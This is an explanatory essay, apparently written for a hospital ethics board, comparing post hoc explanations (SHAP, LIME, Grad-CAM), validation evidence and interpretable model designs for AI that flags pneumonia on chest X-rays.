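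Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, got a similar result from interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP, a bar chart of each input's contribution to the prediction, first. Seven found some part of the chart unclear, and one cardiologist said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. Ten liked that the chart agreed with their own clinical reasoning. Such agreement may lead clinicians to welcome an explanation even if it isn't a good check on the prediction.

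Both studies used tables of measurements, not images. Haas and colleagues also describe an earlier survey on chest X-rays for pneumonia and COVID-19, in which 26 clinicians, including eight radiologists, compared heat maps from Grad-CAM and LIME. The clinicians rated the two methods about equally for relevance and clarity but generally preferred Grad-CAM.

None of these preferences shows that explanations lead to better decisions. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten Italian clinicians ten cases each from a model that predicted whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. Each case came with three explanations, and the clinicians liked SHAP best. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were. They still agreed with 86% of all the predictions, so they must have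 accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

No group judged the same cases without SHAP explanations, so the explanations may not be why the clinicians accepted most of the model's wrong predictions. Those predictions may also have been borderline cases, and "wrong" only meant that they differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic. But the clinicians still rated SHAP as easy to understand and useful for deciding, so a board shouldn't take a vendor's satisfaction survey as evidence that doctors will catch mistakes.

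### How software explains a single film

**LIME** works without access to the network's internals. It divides the X-ray into patches, hides a random selection of them, and records the network's score for the altered image. After many repetitions, it fits a simple formula that gives each patch a weight, so that the weights of the visible patches add up as closely as possible to the network's scores. It highlights the patches with the largest weights. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies for each explanation and blacked out the hidden patches. Real X-rays don't have blacked-out patches, so the network's scores for the altered copies may be a poor guide to how it handled the original.

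**SHAP** uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the model scores a film 0.10 with both lungs hidden, 0.50 with only the right lung visible, 0.20 with only the left, and 0.80 with both. Revealing the right lung raises the score by 0.40 if it comes first and by 0.60 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.50. The left lung adds 0.10 or 0.30, so its share is 0.20. The shares add up to 0.70, the total rise from 0.10 to 0.80.

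Twenty regions would give more than a million combinations, so the software estimates the shares from samples. It also needs something to compare the film with. Chapagai and colleagues used 50 other films, and a different choice could produce a different map.

Similar past cases are easier for a doctor to use. Just before its final step, the network turns each film into a list of numbers. The software searches an archive for the films whose lists are closest to the flagged film's and shows them with their diagnoses. If four of the five closest films came from patients with pneumonia, the doctor can judge whether the likeness is medical. The lists may also be close because the same portable machine took all the films, and the software doesn't show which similarity made them close.

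**Counterfactual images** show how the film would have to change for the flag to disappear. A second network, trained to produce realistic X-rays, alters the film as little as possible until the score falls below the threshold. If a pale patch fades, the patch was probably raising the score. If the letters in the corner of the film fade instead, the model may have learned a shortcut. But the second network can change several things at once, and then the doctor can't tell which one mattered.

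**Written reasons** are sentences that a language model writes after receiving the film, such as "patchy consolidation in the right lower lung, likely infection". Of these formats, only written reasons name a finding and connect it to a diagnosis. But a language model builds its text from likely next words, and if it is separate from the screening model, it has no access to the calculation behind the score. Its sentence could describe the film correctly and still be wrong about why the software flagged it. Chapagai and colleagues see promise in explanations that users can read and question, but think researchers should test whether such explanations reveal errors at new hospitals.

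### What a Grad-CAM heat map is made of

Grad-CAM makes its maps from the network's internal values. In one of the networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested, the last stage before the score divides the film into a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell has 1,024 values, one for each pattern the network has learned to detect. A channel is the set of values for one pattern across the grid. Grad-CAM weights each channel by how strongly it affects z, the raw output that becomes the confidence score. In each cell, it multiplies each channel's value by the channel's weight and adds the results. It then replaces negative totals with zero, enlarges the grid to the size of the film, and adds colour. The smooth outlines on the finished map come from the enlargement, as the grid has only 100 cells.

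Many networks turn this grid into z in two simple steps. Average pooling takes the mean of each channel over all the cells, and a linear layer multiplies each mean by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant called the bias. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the channels, w₁, w₂ and so on their weights, and b the bias, then:

z = b + w₁ × mean(A₁) + w₂ × mean(A₂) + …

The same weights can be applied in each cell before any averaging, which gives the class activation map, M:

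M(cell) = w₁ × A₁(cell) + w₂ × A₂(cell) + …

Averaging first and then adding gives the same result as adding first and then averaging. The mean of M over all the cells is therefore the second equation's right-hand side with each channel replaced by its mean, which is z without the bias:

mean(M) = z − b

In these networks, Grad-CAM produces this same map with the negative values removed. Each cell contributes equally to the channel's mean, so increasing channel 1 by one unit in any one cell changes z by w₁ divided by the number of cells. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore the network's weights divided by the number of cells, and dividing them all by the same number doesn't change the pattern.

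Take a map with only four cells and a bias of zero. The table shows the same four values in two different arrangements.

| Part of the film | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | −1 |
| Upper right | 0 | 1 |
| Lower left | −1 | 4 |
| Lower right | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |

The first map is brightest at the top left and the second at the bottom left. A doctor might suspect a different disease from each map, or believe one map and not the other. But z is 1 in both cases, so both films get a confidence score of 0.73.

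Removing the negative values, which are evidence against pneumonia, also means that two films with different scores can have the same heat map. If the −1 in the first map were −9, the mean would be −1 and the score would drop to 0.27, but Grad-CAM would still show 4, 0, 0 and 1.

A doctor who takes a bright map as further support for a high score is counting the same evidence twice. As Chapagai and colleagues put it, the map rearranges evidence that the score has already summarised. It adds only the location of that evidence. Chapagai and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a newer design without the pooling step, for which the equation relating the map to the score doesn't hold.

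### What the map leaves out, and the reply

The total in each cell combines all 1,024 channels, so the map doesn't show which patterns produced it. A value of 4 could come from one pattern that adds 4, or from several that add 9 and others that subtract 5. A red area over the lower right lung might mean that the network responded to consolidation, or to a tube or the shadow of a rib in the same place. The map also doesn't explain why a pale patch there should mean pneumonia rather than fluid from heart failure, so the doctor has to supply that reason.

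Supporters of case-level explanations reply that an incomplete explanation can be useful. Amann and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods are generally less accurate than models that are explainable in themselves, but think they have value. They argue that developers who can reveal even the main features behind a prediction have an ethical obligation to do so. One author quoted by Blackman and Veerapen compares explanation methods to the ideal gas law, which leaves out much about real gases but still helps people understand them. Blackman and Veerapen accept that simplified explanations can be genuine explanations, but don't think hospitals must require them.

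A radiologist knows what consolidation looks like and may only need to know where to look. If the red area on the heatmap lies over a shoulder or a printed marker, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the flag. If it lies over the lung, they can examine that part of the film again. Where the location isn't enough, a counterfactual image or a similar past case might help show what the network responded to.

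This reply works best when something outside the lungs caused the flag. Many false flags will come from pale patches inside the lungs that aren't pneumonia, such as old scars or fluid, and the heat map would then point to a believable place. Chapagai and colleagues found that the maps for wrong flags were usually as anatomically plausible as the maps for correct ones. People accepted the gas law because they could check its predictions against real gases, and heat maps need a similar check against real errors.

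## The view that test results matter more than explanations

Some researchers think a review board should ask for evidence from testing and not insist on explanations of individual films. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. Supporters of these methods hope they will make staff trust the software, show how it reaches its results and reduce bias. Ghassemi and colleagues think rigorous validation serves these aims more directly and warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

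People who hold this view want both internal and external validation. Internal validation tests the model on new films from the hospitals that supplied its training films, and external validation tests it on films from elsewhere. A model can pass internal validation and still fail external validation. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a pneumonia model from 2018 that performed very well at first and far worse on external validation. The model had been relying on traces of one X-ray machine, which an intensive care unit used mostly for very ill patients. External validation revealed the failure without an explanation of the model's result for any single film, although a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself reveal the cause.

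Ghassemi and colleagues ask for more than good scores on stored X-rays. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) quotes their call for validation "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible", with evidence that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups don't bear more of the harm.

### Why a plausible explanation can mislead

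A heat map doesn't show what the model found in the highlighted area, an omission critics call the interpretability gap. The doctor has to fill that gap, and as Holm explains, people tend to assume the model noticed whatever they would have noticed. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may read a red area over the lower lung as consolidation, while a colleague who suspects heart failure reads it as fluid. Both become more confident, and the map can't show which of them is wrong. Holm, who defends explanations, replies that a written note naming the features that mattered would narrow the gap, but this works only if the note is accurate.

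*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues that a post hoc explanation may not give the model's actual reasons. The paper describes a second, simpler algorithm that developers fit to the model's outputs, not to the patients' diagnoses. This imitation can't be perfect, because then it would be the same as the original. Suppose it agrees with the pneumonia model on 95% of the 10,000 films at the invented hospital. On the other 500, its reasons would support the opposite of what the model reported. Babic and colleagues say such explanations give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better.

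This criticism applies to some methods more than others. LIME fits a simple formula to the network's scores, much as Babic and colleagues describe. In a network with average pooling, Grad-CAM takes its map directly from the calculation behind the score, so the map isn't an imitation, though it leaves out the negative values. The bigger problem with that map is the interpretability gap.

Babic and colleagues also warn that changing a few pixels in a film can produce a very different explanation. Approximate explanations could even hinder the investigation of a mistake, especially if the product combines several opaque components and investigators have to piece together a partial account of each. If regulators allowed only models that a simple explanation could approximate well, they might exclude the most accurate ones, particularly for images.

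Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, reply that an approximation can still help a doctor predict how the output would change if the input changed. They add that people rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgments either. This fairly answers the claim that approximate explanations are worthless, but someone would still have to test whether a particular heat map helps doctors.

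### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London defends relying on test results by pointing out that doctors already accept treatments without knowing why they work. As *Black-box assisted medical decisions* puts the argument, doctors prescribe lithium for mood disorders although neither they nor researchers can explain why it works. Doctors also gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism.

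London thinks that too much faith in explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London argues that where doctors know little about causes, careful testing is a better reason for trust than a convincing account of why something should work. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain can leave diseases undiagnosed.

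London reads the asthma case from the previous section in the same way. The model correctly predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia under the care they usually received. It would have been wrong about their risk without that care, because its data couldn't show that risk. On this reading, the remedy is to test a model for the exact decision it will support and use it only for that decision.

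Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a more general principle, which they call computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a result that comes from a process that is right most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. They name four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known answers and real data
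- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of how developers built the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgment of experts

*Response to our reviewers* (2021) accepts that measures of uncertainty could be added to the list of evidence. It argues that an explanation can't replace this evidence, because another algorithm produces the explanation and someone has to show that this second algorithm is reliable.

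Durán and Jongsma don't think a reliable result settles what a doctor should do. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors both want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. When a reliable model flags pneumonia, a doctor may face the same choice.

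### Where the comparison fails

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. *Lost in digitalization* (Stier, 2026) distinguishes these adaptive systems from locked ones, which stay fixed after training. An adaptive system may have changed since testers examined it.

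A locked pneumonia model resembles a drug in that its weights are the same in every hospital. Its accuracy still depends on the scanners, the patients and how staff take the X-rays. Drugs also affect people differently, but aspirin is the same chemical wherever it is given, while the images a model receives may be very different from one hospital to another.

Accuracy can also change within one hospital. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that learns to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may overestimate how serious these patients' cancers are.

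A board therefore has less reason to rely on tests of X-ray software done elsewhere than on drug trials done elsewhere. This is a reason not to approve software permanently based on such tests, but it doesn't make testing less necessary. London also wants developers to test models on varied data and hospitals to keep reassessing them.

Medical AI has also usually been tested less than drugs. New drugs usually have to go through clinical trials, but Babic and colleagues note that most medical AI in the US has reached the market through the 510(k) route, usually without a trial. Simpler tests are often missing too. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 review of AI in neurosurgery, reports that only 16.7% of studies on diseases of the brain's blood vessels had validated their models on independent data. A board could fully accept that test results matter more than explanations and still have to reject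 a product because the vendor lacks the evidence.

*OASIS +*, which presents a model for predicting deaths in hospital, describes how a model could be tested the way drugs are. Researchers would randomly choose which patients' doctors could see the model's results, and hospitals would adopt the model if those patients did better. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials can reveal overtreatment. For example, a pneumonia model might flag faint patches that would have cleared without antibiotics. Those flags would count as successes in a test on labelled films, but a trial could show that the extra treatment did patients no good.

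Trials can also show whether staff act on a system's output. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of these cases. On past calls, the system recognised more, and sooner. But a randomised trial found no significant difference in the share of cardiac arrests recognised by dispatchers who received the alerts and those who didn't, and dispatchers rarely acted on the alerts adequately.

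The system gave no reasons for its alerts, so supporters of explanations can argue that reasons would have persuaded the dispatchers. But its many false alarms may also have discouraged them from acting on the alerts, and the trial didn't compare alerts with and without explanations. The result does show that a model can beat staff on recorded cases and still fail to improve their work.

### Objections to relying on tests

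Tests cover only the kinds of patients that testers included, and a good result means little if a group was small. If a model misses a share p of the pneumonias in some group, the chance that it misses none among n patients with pneumonia is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a miss rate of 6% has about a 5% chance of missing none of the 50 patients in a test. A perfect result on 50 patients therefore does not rule out a miss rate of nearly 6%, and one on 10 patients does not rule out a miss rate of about 25%. There is no result for a group that nobody tested, such as patients with a new disease.

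Testers can reduce the problem by including more patients from small groups, and hospitals can keep checking results after approval. Explanations have a similar weakness, because a doctor who relies on a heat map for an untested kind of patient needs evidence that the maps are reliable for such patients. Still, a strange map might occasionally alert a doctor to a problem that no test had covered.

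Another objection is that average accuracy doesn't help a doctor who is unsure about a particular X-ray. Stier distinguishes the claim that a system works for a population from the claim that it works for a particular patient. He argues that the second claim is conjecture, and that it becomes hazardous when nobody understands the algorithm.

But doctors use averages from other patients whenever they interpret a blood test, and they can make those averages more specific by looking at a narrower group of patients. In the earlier example, films that scored 0.80 showed pneumonia less often when they came from portable machines. A doctor who knows this can give a portable film's score less weight without knowing how the network calculated it. However, each narrower group contains fewer patients, so its average is less certain.

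The doctor can also examine the patient, look at the film again or order a CT scan. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which otherwise opposes opaque AI, allows its use as a "co-pilot" when the doctor can confirm the result independently. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users request outputs for altered inputs or additional data. For a doubtful X-ray, a doctor might run the software on a second film taken from another angle. If the flag disappeared, the doctor would have a reason for caution, though the new angle could also have caused the change.

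The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. Holm accepts that validation may sometimes be enough, but not when a doctor and patient have to decide together. In an example he takes from other philosophers, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate but not why it ranked this treatment above the others, so she can't weigh the reasons for the recommendation against her own values.

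Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, even though they can't fully explain how the scanners work. In their view, responsibility also means preventing harm, so doctors must be able to judge whether the input is good enough and whether the output is reasonable, but they don't have to become programmers. Patients need to discuss the options and risks with their doctor, who can explain these without explaining the algorithm.

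This reply works better for pneumonia screening than for Holm's example. A flag suggests a finding, and the doctor can usually give the patient separate reasons for treatment, such as a fever, a cough and a visible patch on the film. If the doctor can't see a patch and the patient has few symptoms, the flag may be the only reason for treatment. At the invented hospital, about one flag in four is correct. The doctor could tell the patient that, and it might justify another test, but it would be a weak reason to start antibiotics.

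### What a board still needs explained

People who put testing first still want a good deal explained. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi argued that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because of the population it learned from or gaps in its data. For the pneumonia model, a vendor would have to explain where the training films came from, how the developers decided which ones showed pneumonia, and which patients and machines the tests included. Besides an overall AUROC, the board would need the error rates for different groups and a description of the films on which the model fails.

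London wants developers to state a model's approved uses as clearly as the conditions for which doctors may prescribe a drug. A vendor that had tested its software only for reordering the reading queue couldn't cite those tests to justify leaving unflagged films unread. Hatherley and colleagues defend heat maps, but they also value explanations of the company's choices, including what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with the doctors who would use the product.

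Away from the bedside, Ghassemi would still use post hoc explanations to audit models for flaws and bias, and Babic and colleagues think researchers can use them to form hypotheses to test. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a review in which heat maps showed that many COVID-19 models had used irrelevant parts of chest X-rays, such as the marker for a portable machine. An auditor who saw this could compare the model's accuracy on X-rays with and without the marker.

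*Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Cardiothoracic Imaging* describes a comparison of this kind for two publicly available algorithms that detect pneumothorax. The algorithms had learned to recognise the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition, and their performance differed substantially between patients with and without tubes. A board reviewing such a product would need the figures for patients without tubes, since those with tubes have usually been diagnosed already.

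## The view that the model itself should be understandable

Some researchers would use a model that people can read instead of trying to explain an opaque network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for such interpretable models. An interpretable model's calculation is its explanation, so the explanation can't be wrong about how the model reached its result, as a post hoc explanation can.

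Rudin also shows how little a heat map can reveal, using two maps of the same photograph of a dog. The map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost identical to the map for "transverse flute". If a researcher publishes only the map for the correct label, it appears to explain that label.

Rudin rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most. Readable results helped the team correct its data and assumptions, which improved the predictions far more. In Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that many different models often fit limited data about equally well, and that the larger this set is, the more likely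 it is to include one that people can read.

These examples use tables with meaningful columns, such as age, while an X-ray is only a grid of brightness values. Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, but reports that some interpretable image networks were nearly as accurate as the opaque networks they were built from.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs as well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An ethics board could ask a vendor for that figure even if no law requires it.

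### Why a less accurate model might help patients more

Alex John London, who defends relying on test results, calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate model doesn't help patients unless doctors use its output well. Experts often reject a system's advice even after seeing it perform well, a habit known as algorithm aversion. According to research that Hatherley and colleagues cite, this is more common when users have seen the system make a mistake or can't understand how it works.

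At the invented hospital, the opaque model correctly flags 450 of the 500 patients with pneumonia. If doctors act on 70% of those flags, 315 patients benefit. An interpretable model with 85% sensitivity would correctly flag only 425, but if doctors acted on 80% of those flags, 340 patients would benefit. The interpretable model would benefit more patients than the opaque one as long as doctors acted on more than about 74% of its correct flags.

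The argument depends on figures a hospital would have to measure. Doctors might also act on more of the interpretable model's false positives. Patients may not share the preference for interpretability. In citizens' juries cited by Hatherley and colleagues, people were less inclined to favor interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

### Scoring named findings first

Researchers call a model that scores named findings, like the one described earlier, a concept bottleneck model. A second, simpler model turns those scores into a diagnosis. It never receives the film, so the film can affect the diagnosis only through the scores.

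*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) presents a model of this type called XpertXAI. A radiologist spent about 20 minutes listing the findings that point to each of six labels, including pneumonia. Software searched the report attached to each film for phrases describing these findings and ignored findings that the report ruled out. The network learned to predict the findings from the film, and a decision tree learned to predict the label from the findings.

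The list of findings for pneumonia was consolidation, opacities, pneumonitis and infection. Infection is so close to the diagnosis that it hardly counts as a finding, and a doctor learns little from reading that the model suspects pneumonia because of it.

The example below uses four findings and invented weights. The model multiplies each finding's score by its weight, adds the results and a constant to get z, and converts z into the confidence score with the usual formula. An enlarged heart has a negative weight because it suggests that fluid from heart failure is causing the pale areas.

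| | Score | Weight | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.90 | 4.0 | 3.60 | 0 |
| Other opacity | 0.80 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Constant | | | −3.20 | −3.20 |
| z | | | 1.60 | −2.00 |
| Confidence score | | | 0.83 | 0.12 |

The model flags the film with a confidence score of 0.83, mostly because of consolidation. A radiologist looks at the film, decides that the supposed consolidation is the shadow of a rib, and changes the consolidation score to 0. The confidence score drops to 0.12, below the threshold of 0.50, so the model no longer flags the film. If the radiologist were unsure and entered 0.50 for consolidation, the confidence score would be 0.50.

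The same shadow may also have raised the score for other opacity. Setting both scores to 0 would lower the confidence score to 0.04, so the radiologist has to check related findings together. A vendor's calibration tests normally cover the scores the software produces by itself, so a board would need separate evidence before anyone treated a corrected score as a probability.

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, reversed the second step in a model called XpertCausal. It starts from how strongly each disease tends to cause each finding, and combines these strengths as follows:

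P(finding) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − strength of disease A) × (1 − strength of disease B) × …

The product includes only the diseases that are present, and the leak is the chance that the finding appears when none of the diseases is present. If the leak for opacity is 0.1 and the strengths are 0.6 for pneumonia and 0.3 for heart failure, an opacity appears in 64% of patients with pneumonia alone and 75% of patients with both. The model then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each disease from the findings. If an enlarged heart makes heart failure likely, an opacity becomes weaker evidence of pneumonia.

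A radiologist decided which links the model could use. A version without these limits learned that a collapsed lung can cause an "unremarkable" film. People could spot this mistake because the links were readable.

### Comparing the film with stored examples

A prototype model compares parts of each new film with parts of films it was trained on. The network turns a film into a grid, with a list of numbers for each cell. During training, it learns a set of typical lists, called prototypes. In the original design, developers replace each prototype with the closest list from a real training film, so the software can show the patch that list came from. For a new film, the model finds the cell most similar to each prototype, multiplies that similarity by a weight, and adds up the results to get z.

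A prototype model bases its score on how closely parts of a patient's X-ray resemble parts of earlier patients' X-rays. A doctor might see a patch of the patient's lower right lung beside a patch of consolidation from an earlier patient. Searching an archive for similar X-rays gives a comparable display, but the search takes place after the network has produced its score, so the similarities don't affect it.

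In *Intersection of Performance, Interpretability, and Fairness in Neural Prototype Tree*, Chen, Alfred and colleagues arranged prototypes in a decision tree. At each branching point, or node, the model checks whether the film contains a patch similar enough to that node's prototype, and the result determines which branch it follows. The end of the path gives the probability of disease. Their largest trees had 31 nodes in five levels, so a doctor would read five comparisons for one film, while an auditor would have to examine all 31 prototypes.

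Doctors can also correct some prototype models, for instance by drawing a box on the film and naming the finding inside it. *GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) added a warning when the model matches the boxed area more closely to a different finding. In a simulation on tuberculosis films, the warning flagged 85% of wrongly labelled boxes, but also 16% of correct ones. At a setting that cut false warnings to about 3%, it flagged only 45% of the errors. No doctors took part, so the simulation doesn't show how often real corrections would be wrong.

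### Breaking a trained network into patterns

In a third design, researchers start with an ordinary opaque classifier and look for recurring visual patterns in its internal values. In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reproduce those values using 15,000 units, with only the 32 most active contributing for each film. This limit encourages each unit to respond to one kind of pattern, such as fluid blunting the corner of the lung.

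The researchers repeated the process 100 times, which gave 1.5 million units. They collected the ten films that activated each unit most, and kept about 5,000 units whose films seemed to share a pattern. A simple weighted sum of 20 to 50 of these patterns then gives the diagnosis for each condition. About 400 of the patterns represent medical devices and about 500 represent image artefacts, so an auditor could check whether a diagnosis depends on a tube or a printed marker.

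The patterns don't have names yet. Tang and colleagues plan to have a language model describe them and radiologists check the resulting explanations. The team computed the patterns from both the film and the radiologist's report. Screening software has to work before anyone has written a report, so a hospital would need a version that uses only the film. The system covers consolidation but not pneumonia.

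### How much accuracy these designs cost

The results depend on the design and the disease. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler interpretable model that cuts each film into 64 squares, calculates a separate z for each, and averages them. A map of the squares shows exactly how much each contributed, including evidence against a disease, which Grad-CAM leaves out.

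The table compares these systems with opaque networks. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number, with 1 as a perfect result.

| Model | Task | Interpretable | Opaque | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | Six labels | AUROC 0.797 | 0.683 | None found, but a weak comparison |
| Concept bottleneck trained as one system | Tuberculosis | F1 0.978 | 0.993 | Small |
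| Prototype tree, 31 nodes | Three collections | AUROC 0.810 to 0.853 | 0.805 to 0.847 | None found |
| Prototype tree, 1 node | Three collections | AUROC 0.735 to 0.779 | 0.805 to 0.847 | Large |
| GRAPE, trained in stages | Tuberculosis | F1 0.845 to 0.875 | 0.993 | Large |
| MedicalPatchNet | 14 labels | AUROC 0.902 | 0.911 | Small on average, larger for pneumonia |
| CXR-LanIC | Five findings | Not reported | Accuracy 0.88 | Unmeasured |

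The 31-node trees are the best support for Rudin's view. Their comparison with an opaque network wasn't quite equal, because Chen and colleagues trained separate trees for films taken from the front and from the back, while a single network handled both. They also measured interpretability by counting nodes and didn't ask clinicians whether they could follow the trees.

XpertCausal's large advantage probably owes more to the weakness of the opaque network it was compared with than to its own strength. Chen and colleagues' opaque network reached an AUROC of 0.833 on films from the same Boston collection, although with different labels and a different selection of films. XpertCausal detected consolidation least well of the findings on its list, with an AUROC of 0.72. Rafferty and colleagues give no separate result for pneumonia.

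XpertXAI's results are harder to interpret. Rafferty and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.866 for it and 0.740 for an opaque network. But the opaque network's precision (positive predictive value) was 0.555 and its sensitivity was 0.731, so its F1 can't be above 0.64 if all three figures were averaged the same way. In the 2026 paper, which used revised labels, XpertXAI's F1 was 0.680.

Khanbayov and colleagues recovered nearly all of GRAPE's lost accuracy by letting the whole network adjust to the diagnosis, which raised F1 to 0.990. They attribute this gain to the freer training rather than to reasoning with prototypes. Even in the version trained in stages, the strongest match for a finding fell inside the marked lesion in at most 12% of cases on average, partly because the grid had only 49 cells.

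Prototype models can also perform poorly. Wienholt and colleagues used the default settings to train two older designs on films with 14 possible labels. ProtoPNet did about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.502, and PIP-Net made meaningful predictions for only two labels. The researchers suspect that these designs assume one label per image, while a chest X-ray often shows several conditions. Khanbayov and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because PIP-Net reached an F1 of 0.964 on their tuberculosis films, each of which belonged to one of three classes.

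A board reviewing a pneumonia model should look closely at MedicalPatchNet, because its headline result leaves out pneumonia. That result, an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.908 for the opaque network, covers ten other labels. Wienholt and colleagues write that MedicalPatchNet matched the opaque network except on pneumonia, where larger squares worked noticeably better. Recognising pneumonia may require comparing distant parts of the film, which the model can't do because it scores each square separately. Only about 14 of the 668 test films showed pneumonia, so the size of the drop in performance is uncertain.

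All these models were tested on films from the same collections as their training films. An interpretable model could lose accuracy at a new hospital just as an opaque one can, and these results don't show whether it would lose less.

Clinicians have hardly evaluated these systems. In the XpertXAI study, one radiologist rated explanations for 60 films, 40 with lung cancer and 20 healthy. The radiologist rated XpertXAI's explanations fully relevant for all the healthy films and most of the cancer films, and mostly gave LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM the lowest rating. This is encouraging for lung cancer, but the radiologist didn't rate any pneumonia explanations, and the study didn't measure whether any explanation improved a diagnosis.

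### What readable steps can hide

A score labelled "consolidation" may reflect more than consolidation. Suppose the network in the worked example adds 0.1 to the consolidation score of every film from a portable machine, because patients scanned at the bedside are more often seriously ill. This adds 0.4 to z, so a confidence score of 0.50 would rise to 0.60. The radiologist would see only a slightly higher score for consolidation.

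The risk of hidden information in the finding scores is greatest when developers train both parts of a concept bottleneck together, because the network can then reduce its training penalty by encoding extra information about the diagnosis in those scores. The jointly trained bottleneck in Khanbayov and colleagues' study was very accurate, but its map peaked inside the marked lesion in only 5.5% of cases. The maps were coarse, so this doesn't prove that the scores carried hidden information, but it is a reason not to assume that each score measures the finding it is named after.

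Developers can train the two parts separately, as Rafferty and colleagues did for XpertXAI, so that the network learns only to predict the findings. The network could still learn to associate portable machines with consolidation if they often occur together in the training films. A board can ask how closely the consolidation scores match radiologists' readings, separately for portable and fixed machines.

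Prototypes have the same weakness as a search for similar past films, because the network may match two patches for reasons unrelated to disease. Wienholt and colleagues suspect that ProtoPNet may have matched ribs, printed text or medical devices. Defenders can reply that the stored patch did affect the score and that a radiologist who sees a match between two tubes can disregard it, although the radiologist can do this only when the irrelevant feature is visible.

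Khanbayov and colleagues tried to tie prototypes to medical meanings by training them to match written descriptions of the findings. This brought no reliable improvement, and the 100 prototypes for each finding became nearly identical.

Labelling findings on hundreds of thousands of films by hand would be very expensive. XpertXAI avoids most of this cost by taking labels from existing reports, but radiologists don't mention every finding, and software can misread the reports. A short list of findings also leaves out any sign its author didn't include. Breaking a network into patterns requires no list, but someone then has to name and check thousands of patterns.

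A simple model can also make people think they understand all of it when they don't. In the worked example, anyone can check the weights, but the network that scored consolidation at 0.90 is as opaque as before. MedicalPatchNet leaves the same interpretability gap as a heat map. Rudin describes interpretability as a spectrum, and these models all fall between an opaque network and one people can read from start to finish. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) still considers building interpretability into the model the most promising response to opacity, ahead of post hoc explanations and evidence of reliability.

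Making a model simpler can also make it less fair. Chen and colleagues measured how much sensitivity differed between patient groups. The gaps were largest for the one-node trees, which were the easiest to read. In a collection from Stanford, the average gap between racial groups was 6.9 percentage points for trees with one node and 1.1 for trees with 31. A board choosing between a shorter and a longer model would need the error rates by age, sex and race for both.

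## Whether explanations reveal wrong predictions and shortcuts

Heat maps could protect patients in two ways. A doctor looking at the map for one film might see that the model was wrong to flag it. An auditor looking at hundreds of maps might notice that the model relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's marker on the film, which predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of disease.

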